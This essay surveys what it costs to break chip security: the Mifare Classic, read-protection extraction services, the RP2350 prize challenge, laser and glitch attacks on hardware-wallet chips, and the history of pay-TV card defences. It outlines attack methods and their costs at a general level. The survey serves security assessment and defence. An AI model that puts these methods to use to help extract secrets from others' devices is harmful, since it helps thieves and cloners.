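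NXP's fear was reasonable. After the article appeared on 6 October, anonymous authors posted code online that NXP said made attacks significantly easier. But a ban would have silenced only one of the three groups that, by NXP's own count, had recovered the algorithm. Schneier supported publication because he believed it makes everyone safer in the long run, though any such benefit was very slow to come for the Mifare Classic.

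### Sixteen years of broken cards

After the ruling, NXP said that some customers would need months to change their systems and others years. For the Dutch public transport card, for example, Royal Holloway's *Migration Plan Review for the Dutch OV-Chipkaart* (2010) projected that the operators would be ready to migrate by November 2010, almost three years after the first talk. The operators planned to move slowly unless they detected major fraud. During the change, the replacement card had to support the old Mifare protocol as well as the new one, which used a public algorithm.

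Elsewhere the old cards remained on sale. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, says they are still very popular because replacing the surrounding systems is expensive. Around 2020 the Chinese manufacturer Fudan released an unlicensed compatible chip protected against the known attacks that need only the card. Teuwen found a backdoor in it that exposes all of a card's keys within minutes to hours. His employer, the security company Quarkslab, found such cards in many hotels in the United States, Europe and India.

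### How much credit to give a hidden design

An assessor should assume that one laboratory project will defeat any protection that depends on a hidden design. Such protections include secret ciphers and the hidden paths of a shield's wires, as on the Infineon chip that Tarnovsky attacked.

Defenders of obscurity can argue that it delays attacks. Crypto-1 stayed out of public view for 14 years and Legic Prime for nearly two decades, both longer than many products last. Even Nohl and colleagues agreed that secrecy adds security in the short run, and under the certification tables it can add up to 9 points for identification.

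It can also delay attackers for longer on a more complicated chip. Plötz and Nohl thought that fully reverse-engineering a processor with millions of gates was impractical with their tools. They thought the best defences were features too small for an optical microscope and a layout that mixes the security circuits with everything else. But security functions are often small, separate blocks that an attacker can study without analysing the rest of the chip, and electron microscopes can image the smaller features. Nohl and colleagues did not know how much more reverse-engineering would cost if a chip were deliberately obfuscated.

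The 14 years are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they only measure the time before anyone published. According to Teuwen, a Fudan patent application from 2001 appears to describe the Crypto-1 protocol, six years before the talk in Berlin. If so, at least one other company understood the protocol while customers still believed it was secret. A maker cannot tell when this kind of protection has ended. The Mifare cards also stayed in service for longer after the break than before it.

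A secret design therefore offers some protection when the protected information will soon lose its value, or when the maker can replace the product quickly. It should not count as protection for a chip that will be in use for a decade. Such a chip needs keys that differ between chips and an algorithm that stays secure after it is published. Even a key is exposed if the chip stores it encrypted under a secret algorithm, along with everything needed to decrypt it. Starbug and Nohl describe bank security modules built this way, and estimate that breaking one usually takes more than $100,000 of effort.

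## The price of reading an ordinary microcontroller

Companies that want to keep a program secret often store it in an ordinary microcontroller and turn on its read protection, a setting that stops standard debugging tools from copying the memory. These chips generally lack the shields and sensors of a secure microcontroller and are not certified to resist attack. A competitor can pay a specialist firm to extract the program, and the price is at the low end of what it costs to break a chip.

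### How read protection fails

Attackers can defeat many of these settings without opening the package. *Microcontroller Readback Protection* (Khan, 2020), a white paper for the security company NCC Group, describes a family of Nordic radio chips on which a debugger could not read the memory directly but could still control the processor. A researcher used that control to make the processor read out the memory. On older PIC18F chips from Microchip, an attacker can erase one block of memory, load a new program into it and use that program to copy the other blocks. Microchip corrected this in later models but was still selling the older ones in 2020.

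If the setting itself is sound, an attacker can turn to fault injection or open the chip. Khan's estimates separate the work of developing an attack from the work of repeating it:

| Route | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging port only partly closed | Weeks or months | Seconds or minutes, with equipment under $100 |
| Error in the chip's start-up program | Days or months | Often rapid, at very little cost |
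| Fault injection | Days or months | Minutes, with equipment at $300 to $3,000 |
| Invasive attack | $1,000 to $1 million | One or two days in a laboratory |

Khan concludes that an attacker can defeat the read protection on most general-purpose microcontrollers for, at most, a few tens of thousands of dollars.

### Who buys extracted programs

The main customers seem to be firms that copy other firms' products. In 2018 the developers of Gnuk, free software for a small USB device that holds its owner's encryption keys, discussed the trade on their mailing list after one of them found a Chinese company offering to read the STM32F103, the popular microcontroller that Gnuk ran on. A reply, *STM32F103 flash ROM read-out service* (tomli, 2018), reported that such services had existed since at least 2012 and that rogue competitors used them to make cheap clones. A search in Chinese found many advertisements,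 as well as complaints on engineering forums from companies whose products had been copied.

A copier can also save money on the chip, because a program extracted from a genuine STM32F1 could run on a cheaper substitute. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (Obermaier, Schink and Moczek, 2020) describes many competitors to the STM32F1 series that sell compatible replacements or counterfeits at a fraction of the original price.

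Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* says that laboratories doing the related work of reconstructing a chip's circuit get much of their business from chipmakers looking for patent infringements by competitors. They also analyse the chips that lock out unofficial accessories, and this analysis is lawful if the aim is compatibility. By the late 1990s, some pay-TV pirates were hiring them too. Many of the laboratories were in Canada, where copying pay-TV cards was legal until 2002, although pay-TV operators sued at least two of them.

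Khan reports that some extraction firms charge under $2,000 for an invasive attack on many common microcontrollers. These firms are often in countries with weaker intellectual property protection, such as Russia and China. He took the figure from a seller's own page, but it is plausible, because at the $100 an hour Anderson gives for hiring a focused ion beam (FIB) machine, two eight-hour days would cost $1,600. Neither Khan nor tomli gives a delivery time. One or two days covers only the laboratory work, and a customer would also wait for shipping and for other jobs in the queue.

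Less common chips are likely to cost more to read, because the firm may have to develop an attack first. In 2018 tomli found many companies offering to read the STM32F1 but only one or two offering to read the GD32, a rival family. Tomli found no public offers to read two kinds of programmable smartcard, BasicCard and JavaCard.

### What a quoted price proves

A low fixed price for a named chip suggests that the seller has already solved it. Suppose an attack costs $30,000 to develop and $1,000 to repeat. The seller breaks even at a price of

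price = $1,000 + $30,000 / number of customers

With 30 customers, each pays $2,000. A single customer with an unusual chip would pay $31,000, close to Khan's upper limit for general-purpose chips. A $2,000 quotation is therefore evidence about the cost of exploitation, not identification, because other customers have paid most of the cost of finding the attack.

An advertisement is much weaker evidence than a completed job. Publishing one costs almost nothing, and the seller may succeed only on certain revisions of the chip, or may take a deposit before knowing whether the job is possible. The Gnuk developers had heard the price only from an unconfirmed source. They did not know whether the service worked, and tomli suggested raising donations to pay a company to attack one of their own devices. This would have been a good test, because they could have compared the result with what they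 had stored. The complaints about copied products are better evidence than the advertisements, though a copier could also have obtained a program from an employee or a factory.

*An Interesting Find* (carlossless, 2026) reports one such check of a tool for reading STM32 chips set to the weaker of two levels of read protection. On a chip with 128 kilobytes of program memory, the tool returned the correct contents, followed by meaningless padding because it did not stop at the end of the memory. This shows that the tool works on this model at the weaker setting, but not that anyone can read the same chip at the stronger one.

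A lack of offers to read a chip is also weak evidence that the chip is secure. Few people may want its contents, and a pay-TV pirate with a working attack on a smartcard would have little reason to advertise it publicly. PT SWARM's *Gigavulnerability readout protection bypass on GigaDevice GD32 MCUs* reports that researchers have bypassed the GD32's read protection as well.

### A $20,000 prize for a one-dollar chip

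Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, avoided some of these problems in a public test by setting the price in advance and checking the results. Its RP2350 microcontroller, released in August 2024, costs about a dollar. The chip's secure boot is supposed to let it run only programs signed by the owner. Its keys and settings are stored in one-time-programmable memory made of antifuses, tiny links that a voltage pulse permanently turns into conductors.

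The RP2350 has more protection than most chips at this price. Glitch detectors halt it when they sense a disturbance in the power supply, and a small coprocessor double-checks important values and adds random delays to make faults harder to time. *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, a conference talk about the attacks, describes it as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against fault injection. Raspberry Pi cites no Common Criteria certificate for these defences, but it hired outside specialists to test them before the launch.

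Raspberry Pi opened the challenge at DEF CON that August, offering $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from a locked chip within 30 days (*Can you hack our new chip*). When nobody did, Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of December. By then it had four valid entries, according to its *Security through transparency*, published in January 2025. It paid the full prize for each, a total of $80,000. Hextree, a security training company that Raspberry Pi had commissioned to examine the chip, found a fifth attack outside the contest.

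| Attacker | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Cutting power to the one-time memory at a chosen moment | The chip started with debugging switched on |
| Marius Muench | Briefly lowering the supply voltage | The chip ran an unsigned program |
| Kévin Courdesses | A laser pulse through the back of the chip | The signature check examined the wrong program |
| IOActive | Imaging the one-time memory with a FIB | A partial reading of the stored bits |
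| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | The memory holding the secret stayed unlocked |

All five attacks require physical access to the chip. According to the *USENIX WOOT'25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the power-cutting and laser attacks also require irreversible changes to the chip, which could destroy it.

The attackers got past the glitch detectors in different ways. Muench attacked a start-up program that runs on a slower clock than the detectors were calibrated for, as the slides by Muench and colleagues show. Hextree's pulses affected only a small area, so detectors elsewhere on the chip could miss them. Courdesses used light to avoid disturbing the power supply. *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025), which he published under the name courk, describes a laser bench he designed and includes the manufacturing files.

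IOActive's attack did not recover the complete secret, because it read the memory cells in pairs and could show only whether a pair contained any 1s. A random 128-bit secret would fill 64 pairs, about 16 of which would read as zeros. Each of the other 48 would have three possible values, leaving 3⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²², candidates. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take over two million years. IOActive thought further work with the FIB might separate the cells in each pair. It also believed the method would apply to antifuse memories generally, but had not tested it on others.

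The prize is a poor measure of what an attack costs. Muench called his entry a multi-month project with many dead ends. Three months of a specialist's time could easily cost more than the prize, and he had no assurance of winning. The entrants also gained a publication and a reputation. The fact that nobody claimed the first $10,000 within a month is little evidence of the chip's strength, because 30 days is a short time to learn a new design.

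Repeating an attack takes far less effort than developing it. Hextree's *The RP2350 Hacking Challenge* describes a circuit board, given out at DEF CON, on which people can recreate the attack on the memory's power supply. Muench's attack would score about 15 points on the European certification scale: 11 for over a month of an expert's work with standard equipment, and 4 for a proficient attacker to repeat it within an hour. That score is too low for the chip to earn any rating. If each repetition took most of a day, the total would still be 18, well below the 31 needed for AVA_VAN.5.

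### Repairing the chip, and breaking it again

Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults in succession, and the cost and complexity of a laser attack. Customers could block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by changing settings, but the power-cutting and laser attacks had no remedy on existing chips.

A revised chip, the A4, followed in July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says that the A4 fixed every attack except IOActive's. Against that attack, Raspberry Pi had recommended storing each bit as a pair of opposite values, so that every pair looks the same to the attacker. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock, but it had already sold over half a million boards carrying the RP2350. The fixes were changes to the chip's wiring, so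 they can't be applied to chips already in use.

The A4 lasted about 14 months before someone published a successful attack. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes the attack by Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a hardware-wallet maker. The researchers set up an A4 as in the original challenge, with the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. They used the faint light from switching transistors to find the circuit that controls debugging. They then turned debugging back on with laser pulses at two nearby points and recovered a secret from the one-time memory.

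The researchers worked in a well-equipped laboratory, with equipment that cost about $250,000. A cheaper bench might be enough now that they have published what to target. The original chip was also broken with a laser, which Courdesses had built on a limited budget.

A second contest, which also began in July 2025, has gone better for the maker. It offers $20,000 for a side-channel attack on the software that decrypts programs when the chip starts. Nobody had succeeded after three months, and Raspberry Pi extended the deadline (*RP2350 hacking challenge 2*, 2025). There was still no winner after almost six months, so the company made the task easier by removing the random ordering of operations (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). It later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026.

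This is modest evidence that the countermeasures work against power measurements. The prize may be too small to attract the people best able to win it, and the contest tests only one kind of attack. An attacker who can read the one-time memory, as Ledger Donjon did, does not need to take measurements during decryption if the decryption key is stored there.

### What a certified chip should cost by comparison

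None of these prices can be used to estimate the price of breaking a certified chip. The $2,000 that an extraction firm charges is for an attack that has already been worked out, on a chip that was never designed to resist laboratory attacks. Khan notes that purpose-built security processors tend to resist invasive attacks better. Their defences can make an attack more work to develop, and some add work for every further chip.

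The prices are more useful for judging chips that advertise security without a high-level certificate. Khan describes how a researcher used voltage glitches to defeat the protection on a Nuvoton microcontroller marketed as resistant to fault injection. The RP2350 had dedicated defences and had been tested by outsiders, but five methods still broke it within five months. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) presents all five as successful despite those defences. A buyer should therefore not assume that a glitch detector or secure boot puts a chip in the same class as one certified at AVA_VAN.5.

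The challenge is also a reason to be cautious about certificates. The RP2350 survived a month of public attack before several independent teams broke it over the next few months. A certification laboratory should find more in a few months than an outsider would, but attackers can keep working after the laboratory stops, and Raspberry Pi's experience suggests that a few more months and people can matter a great deal.

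A certified chip cannot protect a secret that an ordinary microcontroller beside it handles, as can happen in some hardware wallets. If the program on the ordinary chip receives the key, or controls when the certified chip may use it, an attacker may need to spend only what it costs to break the ordinary chip.

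## Certified and uncertified chips in hardware wallets

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency and signs payments with them. The keys all derive from one master secret, the seed. Many wallets also show the owner the seed as a list of 12 or 24 words to write down as a backup. Anyone who learns the seed can spend the money from anywhere. The owner unlocks the wallet with a PIN or password, so a thief has to get past that or extract the seed.

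These wallets are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of chips, because they hold nearly identical secrets and face the same likely attackers but use very different chips. Most of the published attacks also come from one laboratory, Ledger Donjon, which belongs to the wallet maker Ledger, a competitor of the companies whose products the laboratory breaks.

| Wallet | Chip guarding the seed, PIN or password | Certificate cited by the researchers |
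|---|---|---|
| Trezor One, Trezor T, KeepKey | STM32 microcontroller | None |
| Coldcard Mk2 | Microchip ATECC508A | None |
| Coldcard Mk3, OneKey Mini | Microchip ATECC608A | None |
| Coldcard Mk4 | Microchip ATECC608B and Analog Devices DS28C36 | None |
| Trezor Safe 3 and Safe 5 | Infineon Optiga Trust M | EAL6+ |
| Tangem card | Samsung S3D232A | EAL6+ |
| Trezor Safe 7 | Tropic Square TROPIC01, plus two other layers | None for the TROPIC01 |

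EAL 6 includes AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability testing in Common Criteria, so the Infineon and Samsung chips passed that level. Microchip, Analog Devices and Tropic Square also describe their chips as secure, and some of them call their chips secure elements, but anyone can use that name without a certificate.

### Seeds in an ordinary microcontroller

The Trezor One and Trezor T kept the seed in a general-purpose STM32 microcontroller with its read protection switched on. Ledger Donjon's *Unfixable Seed Extraction on Trezor* describes an attack that defeats this protection. The first version took an expert a full day with equipment worth more than $100,000. The team then redesigned the attack around a circuit board that cost about $100. The new version took three minutes to prepare and two minutes to extract the seed, and it worked on all of the roughly 20 devices they tried.

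Ledger Donjon kept its method secret, but in January 2020 the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken published a similar one, three months after warning Trezor. Kraken needed 15 minutes with the wallet and several hundred dollars of equipment, and estimated that a simple mass-produced tool could sell for about $75. The attack used voltage glitches. One reopened a loading program that the wallet had locked, and another made that program skip the check it runs before reading out the memory.

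The wallet encrypted the seed with the owner's PIN, but this added little protection. Kraken could try every four-digit PIN in under two minutes. At Kraken's speed of about 85 guesses a second, finding a nine-digit PIN would take up to 136 days, but Ledger Donjon estimated that a fast computer could do it in a few minutes.

Trezor could not fix the wallets with an update because the weakness was in the microcontroller. Owners could add a passphrase that the wallet does not store, but Ledger Donjon calculated that the passphrase would need about 37 random characters to be as strong as the seed.

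An attack's failure rate matters to a thief who has only one wallet, as it does with the TPM in a stolen laptop. Grand and Wouters report in *STM32F2 / F4 Fault Injection* that earlier techniques could corrupt the device or destroy its data. They refined the attack and extracted the memory of dozens of devices without a failure.

### Three versions of an uncertified chip

Coinkite's Coldcard Mk2 stored its seed in a separate chip, the ATECC508A. This secure memory holds keys and short pieces of data and releases them only under conditions the wallet maker sets. According to Hériveaux's *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, the chip had no known public certification of its resistance to attack. Anyone could buy samples and read the full data sheet without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

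The chip did have defences, including a metal mesh over the circuit, encrypted memory and its own clock and voltage regulator. Hériveaux, who worked at Ledger Donjon, confirmed that voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses did not work. His conference slides, *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory* (Hériveaux, 2020), list no countermeasures against lasers, so he used a laser.

He opened the package from the back and compared the chip's power use when it allowed a read and when it refused one. He used the point where the two recordings diverged to estimate when to fire the laser. He made 343,617 attempts in a day of automated testing, and 1,546 of them returned data that the chip marked as valid, but none of it was the secret. The laser had sometimes made the chip run the wrong command, which generated a new key and overwrote the data he was trying to steal.

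Once he found settings that avoided this, he extracted the secret from a fresh chip in under two minutes. Finding the flaw had taken less than a month. The laser had destroyed two chips before the first success, and he had ruined others by misconfiguring them.

The equipment cost about $200,000, according to Ledger Donjon's *Lit by Laser* (2020). Coinkite replied that the work had probably taken several person-years and that only "nation-state-like actors" could do it. The two estimates of labour can both be right if Coinkite's includes building the tools and learning to use them. Coinkite also objected that a thief gets only one chance to remove and open the chip without breaking it. That is fair, although grinding down the silicon, one of the delicate steps Coinkite listed, turned out to be unnecessary.

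The attack would score about 20 points on the European scale, below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. It would get 11 points because an expert needed under a month and specialised equipment, and 9 because a proficient attacker could repeat it within a day.

Microchip's successor chip, the ATECC608A, kept the same silicon but had rewritten firmware. The firmware checked twice whether a read was allowed, and it read the data twice and compared the results, so the old attack failed. Hériveaux (2021), in *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections*, tried one fault per command, then two, then four. Four faults got data out of the chip, but it was still encrypted. He studied why and found that two faults at the right moments produced the unencrypted secret 93.7 per cent of the time.

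Repeated checks help most when each fault is unlikely to succeed, because the attacker's chances multiply. If each fault succeeds 5 per cent of the time, four in a row succeed once in 160,000 attempts. Hériveaux found an easier target in the memory that stores the chip's settings, where the two faults he needed succeeded about 96 and 98 per cent of the time, which multiply to about 94 per cent. He did not have to aim precisely, and thought equipment costing under $10,000 might be enough. He also credited his work on the older chip with helping him break the newer one.

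Microchip's third version, the ATECC608B, added random delays and up to eight checks on the same silicon. Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, got past all eight checks but received useless data. He then attacked other commands and recovered secrets from three hardware wallets. Two of the steps must succeed together, and they worked about 40 and 20 per cent of the time. If they are independent, a run succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, far less often than on the ATECC608A. Mouchous and Abdellatif (2023), in *OneKey is all it takes*, also found the newer version much harder to fault and much more likely to lose its data during an attack.

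### Attacks on the chip next door

Mouchous and Abdellatif studied the OneKey Mini, which paired an ATECC608A with an STM32 microcontroller, and found that they could get its seed without a laser. The ATECC608A released the seed to anyone who knew a key it shared with the microcontroller, and they extracted that key from the microcontroller with electromagnetic pulses. OneKey had also configured the ATECC608A not to require the PIN before releasing the seed.

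On wallets made before a code change in May 2022, an attacker did not even need to attack the microcontroller. The factory software had requested a random key from the ATECC608A too early in the setup, when the chip returns only a fixed test pattern, so all these wallets had the same key. This is a class break. Mouchous and Abdellatif could attack later wallets within a day. They contacted OneKey several times and had no substantive answer after six months.

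Coinkite instead made the attacker break more chips. The Coldcard Mk4 stores the encrypted seed in the ATECC608B and divides the decryption key between its microcontroller and a second secure chip, the DS28C36. Abdellatif and Hériveaux report in *DeepCover DS28C36* that they spent several weeks firing single laser pulses at this second chip without success. They then recorded its power use 100,000 times each for a protected and an unprotected page of memory. A statistical comparison revealed two moments when the chip checked the protection. One pulse at each of those moments extracted the data 99 per cent of the time, and an attacker could repeat the whole attack within a day.

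Coinkite's *Donjon Faults SE2 on Mk4* stresses that Ledger Donjon did not obtain a seed. By then Ledger Donjon had broken all three types of chip, but in separate attacks. To get the seed, a thief would have to remove, open and attack all three chips from the same wallet. If each attack had an 80 per cent chance of success, the thief would get the seed about half the time.

Trezor added a certified chip, an Infineon Optiga, to its Safe 3 wallet, released in late 2023. The chip checks the PIN and counts wrong guesses. While the wallet is locked, nothing in the microcontroller's memory reveals the owner's secrets. Ledger Donjon's *Why Secure Elements make a crucial difference to Hardware Wallet Security* (2025) acknowledges that this design defeats the cheap attack on stolen Trezors. The laboratory did not report attacking the Optiga, so the Safe 3 shows that attackers had good reason to avoid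 the certified chip, but it is weaker evidence of how well the chip would withstand a laser.

Trezor's Safe wallets still used a microcontroller to generate the seed and sign payments. The microcontroller in the Safe 3 is a relabelled STM32 from the same vulnerable family. Ledger Donjon removed the chip, extracted the secret it uses to identify itself to the Optiga, installed altered software and soldered it back. The wallet still passed Trezor's authenticity check, because the Optiga checks that the microcontroller has the secret but not what software it is running.

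Trezor's desktop application also checks for altered software. It sends the wallet a random number, and the wallet must combine it with its entire program and return a short digest of the result. An attacker therefore has to keep the genuine program on the device, which leaves little memory for an altered one. Ledger Donjon got around this check as well, and considers any check that relies on a full memory brittle because software can be compressed.

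An altered wallet could choose its seed from only about 4.3 billion possibilities. The attacker could list them all, wait for the owner to deposit money and take it remotely. This threatens people who receive a wallet after an attacker has handled it. The Block's *Trezor discloses potential vulnerability in older Safe 3 crypto wallets* (2025) reports that the attack is largely "theoretical" and would probably affect only people who bought their wallet third-hand. "Theoretical" is too strong, because Ledger Donjon carried out the attack, but the description of who is at risk is reasonable. Resoldering the chip by hand may leave traces. Nobody had published a fault attack on the Safe 5's newer microcontroller by March 2025.

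### A certified chip with one weak check

Tangem's wallet is a plastic card with only one chip, a certified Samsung chip that runs Tangem's own firmware. In July 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* described how the laboratory took over such a card.

Tangem sells its cards in linked sets of two or three, and an owner who forgets the password can reset it with two of the cards. Ledger Donjon looked for the moment when the firmware checks that a reset is authorised. A single laser pulse at that moment made a card accept a new password without the old one or a second card. Turning off the recovery feature did not prevent this.

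Finding the right spot was difficult. The chip responded to some laser pulses by writing to its permanent memory, and after about 256 such writes a card stopped working for good. The researchers suspected that the chip was counting alarms. They monitored its power use and cut the supply whenever an unexpected write began, which extended a card's life from a few minutes to over a day. They later repeated the attack on two more cards. Each took about two hours, and every attempt succeeded. The equipment cost about $250,000. Tangem cannot update cards it has already sold.

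It is debatable whether this counts as a break of a chip certified at the highest level. The laser caused an error that the attacker could exploit, despite the chip's countermeasures. The key never left the card, but the attacker could sign payments with it, which is enough to steal the funds. Ledger Donjon cites a certificate for Samsung's chip but mentions none for Tangem's firmware, which relied on a single check for a sensitive operation. Certified chips often depend on their software to check such decisions more than once. The attack is therefore strong evidence against trusting a product just because it contains a certified chip, and weaker evidence that Samsung's certificate was wrong.

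Nilov's *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report* defends Tangem's cautious reaction to alarms. Most Tangem customers have no written copy of their seed, so a card that erased its keys after a false alarm could leave them without their money. Smartcard makers had the same problem with the clock sensor they eventually switched off. The trade-off is reasonable, but it does not explain why there was only one check, since a second would not have erased anything.

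Nilov also argues that an attacker would need prolonged access to the card without the owner's knowledge. A thief needs the card for about two hours, and an owner who notices the theft is safe only after moving the money with another card from the set. Nilov knows of no real losses from laser attacks on any hardware wallet. That is plausible, though a victim might never find out how the thief did it.

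### The case for open hardware

Trezor's Safe 7 includes a secure element called the TROPIC01. Tropic Square publishes the chip's circuit design and most of its firmware, and gave samples to the Ledger Donjon laboratory for testing. The laboratory began on 23 December 2025 and had its first successful attack on 26 January 2026.

Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes an attack that the chip's published code made easier. The code showed that the chip made the final comparison in its signature check on new firmware only once, although another routine made its comparison twice to protect against faults. One laser pulse caused the chip to accept altered firmware, and another caused it to run that firmware at startup. Achieving both took about an hour on average. The chip's laser detectors, among the few parts whose design is secret, did not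 stop the attack.

Running altered firmware did not at first reveal the secrets that the chip protects with the PIN. A separate circuit guards them, and Ledger Donjon spent a month failing to get past it. Tropic Square's engineers then found a way through and told the laboratory that one existed, without describing it. This prompted Ledger Donjon to try again, and it succeeded.

Tropic Square temporarily disabled the mode in which the chip accepts new firmware, but Ledger Donjon forced the chip back into that mode with another laser pulse and could still complete the attack in under an hour. Tropic Square acknowledged that every production chip in use was affected. Its *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) rates the severity as medium, partly because an attacker must have the device. The company planned to deliver corrected chips in late 2026. A hardware wallet is meant to stay secure after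 theft, when the attacker already has the device, and Tropic Square accepts that valuable, easily stolen devices need a stricter assessment.

Trezor (2026) told customers that their money was safe because the TROPIC01 holds neither the keys to their funds nor the wallet backup, and because two other layers protect the PIN. Ledger Donjon did not report breaking either of those layers. Trezor also argued that chips covered by non-disclosure agreements are worse for customers, because a wallet maker that learns of a flaw may be unable to tell them.

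The TROPIC01 supports this argument. Its customers learned what had failed, what an attack required, how well the temporary remedy worked and that the maker had itself found a second flaw. Openness does not seem to have made the chip unusually easy to break. The first attack took about five weeks, with access to the source code, while Hériveaux had broken the closed ATECC508A in less than a month. An attack on the Tangem card also succeeded, although its Samsung chip had no public documentation.

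But publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone reviews it. The single comparison was visible in the code, and the chip still went into production with it. Certification requires a laboratory to spend months attacking the chip before it is sold, and an open chip can go through the same process.

### Test results from a competitor

Ledger sells wallets built on certified secure elements, so it gains when uncertified ones fail. It also uses its laboratory's findings in its marketing. One of its case studies describes an earlier flaw in Tangem cards, from June 2025, that let an attacker guess passwords by cutting the power at the right moment. Tangem replied in *Rumor vs. Reality* that the technique would destroy the chip before it succeeded. The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (2026) reports that after the laser attack, Tangem urged people to remember that the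 laboratory belongs to one of its largest competitors.

This conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Kraken broke the same Trezor models, Tropic Square confirmed the attack on its chip and extended it, and Coinkite praised the research into its own products. Tangem disputed the importance of the laser attack but not its result. The conflict matters more for which products Ledger Donjon chooses and which results it publishes. The laboratory says it uses its equipment on Ledger's wallets too, but a company that finds a flaw in its own product has good reason to repair it quietly, so the list of broken wallets can't be used to rank wallets by security.

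Unequal access to the chips also skews the comparison in favour of certified ones. Researchers could buy the ATECC508A freely and read its data sheet, which Microchip appears to have restricted around the time of Ledger Donjon's disclosure. Certified chips usually come with non-disclosure terms from the start, so fewer outsiders study them.

Even with these biases, the gap between ordinary microcontrollers and dedicated security chips is too large to dismiss. Reading a Trezor One took about $100 of equipment and five minutes, while the security chips withstood cheap voltage glitches or led researchers to use a laser. The gap between uncertified and certified security chips is much less clear. Ledger Donjon's equipment cost about $200,000 for the uncertified ATECC508A and $250,000 for the certified Samsung chip in the Tangem card. The Samsung chip made the search for an attack harder by disabling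 cards, but one case cannot separate the effect of certification from that of Samsung's design. This comparison includes no published laser attack on the Optiga, the other certified chip.

Those prices are for equipment that one laboratory owned, and an attacker may need less. Tropic Square put the cost of equipment for attacking its chip at over €30,000. Ledger Donjon's *Mounting a low-cost laser bench* (2022) explains how the laboratory built a simpler second setup, and Mouchous and Abdellatif used inexpensive optics against the ATECC608A. The Finnish company Fraktal has since released plans for a laser rig costing about $500, according to *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*. No one has reported a successful attack on a chip certified at AVA_VAN.5 using any of these cheaper setups. The Trezor attack became about a thousand times cheaper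 once the people developing it knew what to do. But it needed only a voltage glitch, and the price of a laser attack on a certified chip is unlikely to fall as far or as fast.

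## How long the countermeasures held

A buyer who will depend on a chip for years needs to know what it costs to break today and how long its protection is likely to last. Two intervals help answer the second question. The time to first break runs from a product's launch (or its first certificate, if the launch date is unknown) to the first published attack that defeats it. The exposed period runs from that attack until the last affected chips leave service.

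The time to first break is only an upper limit on how long the protection held, because someone may have broken the chip earlier without disclosing it. Researchers who intend to publish also wait. Researchers found ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's chips, in January 2017 but kept it from the public until October so that manufacturers could prepare. Some flaws, including ROCA, are present from the day the product ships. Buyers then never had the protection they paid for, and the interval only measures how long it took someone to find and disclose the flaw.

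### Pay-TV cards, replaced generation by generation

Pirates broke one type of pay-TV card after another from about 1994. By 1999, according to Kömmerling and Kuhn, the industry had updated its security processors several times. If "several" means at least three updates in those five years, a generation lasted less than two years on average. Kömmerling and Kuhn do not date the individual generations, but Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes the order in which pirates defeated the defences.

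Some early pay-TV systems gave each new customer a card that could open every channel, then broadcast messages cancelling the channels the customer had not paid for. Pirates placed a device between the card and the decoder that discarded these messages. When operators fixed such flaws, pirates turned to probing the chip's bus. Operators had spare keys and algorithms ready, but Kömmerling found a way to make the processor read out its whole memory, including the spares.

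The operators then added cipher hardware, which a pirate could not copy as easily as software. In the first version, a separate chip inside the card always computed the key for the current programme, and the main processor controlled whether to release it. Attackers tapped the wire between the two chips. The next version put the cipher on the same chip as the processor, so attackers had to reconstruct the cipher's circuit from photographs, which they could do by hand for a few thousand gates. Kömmerling and Kuhn wrote that semi-automatic image processing could map large parts of a processor within a few days.

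The card's memory also limited what designers could do. An attacker with only a few needles had to repeat the same exchange with the card many times, recording different wires each time. A counter that never allowed a repeat would have prevented this, but the memory cells of the time wore out after 10,000 to a million writes, and some cards handled over a thousand exchanges an hour. At that rate, even the best cells would have failed after about six weeks of continuous use.

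Countermeasures in games consoles held longer. In 2000, Sony gave the PlayStation 2 a chip-based check meant to block unlicensed accessories. Anderson reports that rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up.

Pay-TV operators could at least keep the exposed period short by replacing cards, because they knew who their subscribers were and a new card was cheap compared with a new decoder.

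### The shield and the unguarded back

STMicroelectronics introduced the active shield in 1995, and Kömmerling and Kuhn had published a weakness in one of its shields by May 1999, so the early design held for at most about four years. According to Anderson, attackers could also use a needle to keep the shield's sensor wire at a steady voltage, although this was fragile. Other makers used several wires carrying real signals, so an attacker who cut them had to repair them with a focused ion beam (FIB). Tarnovsky's bridges on the Infineon chip were repairs of this kind. Shields remained useful after 1999 because they forced attackers to use more expensive tools.

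These shields cover only the front of the chip, above the wiring, and the back is bare silicon. Kömmerling and Kuhn warned in 1999 that an attacker could thin a chip from behind, locate single transistors with infrared light and make contact with them through the silicon. They thought that pirates had probably not done this yet, but that designers of new chips had to allow for it.

Fourteen years later, Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues (2013), in *Breaking and entering through the silicon*, demonstrated a way in through the back of the chip. The team of six included Tarnovsky and Starbug, who had worked on the Mifare Classic. Designers had buried important signals under many layers of metal to protect them from attackers at the front, which made the back more attractive, according to the abstract of a ToorCon talk, *Backside IC analysis* (2013). An attacker coming from the back reaches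 the transistors without passing through those layers.

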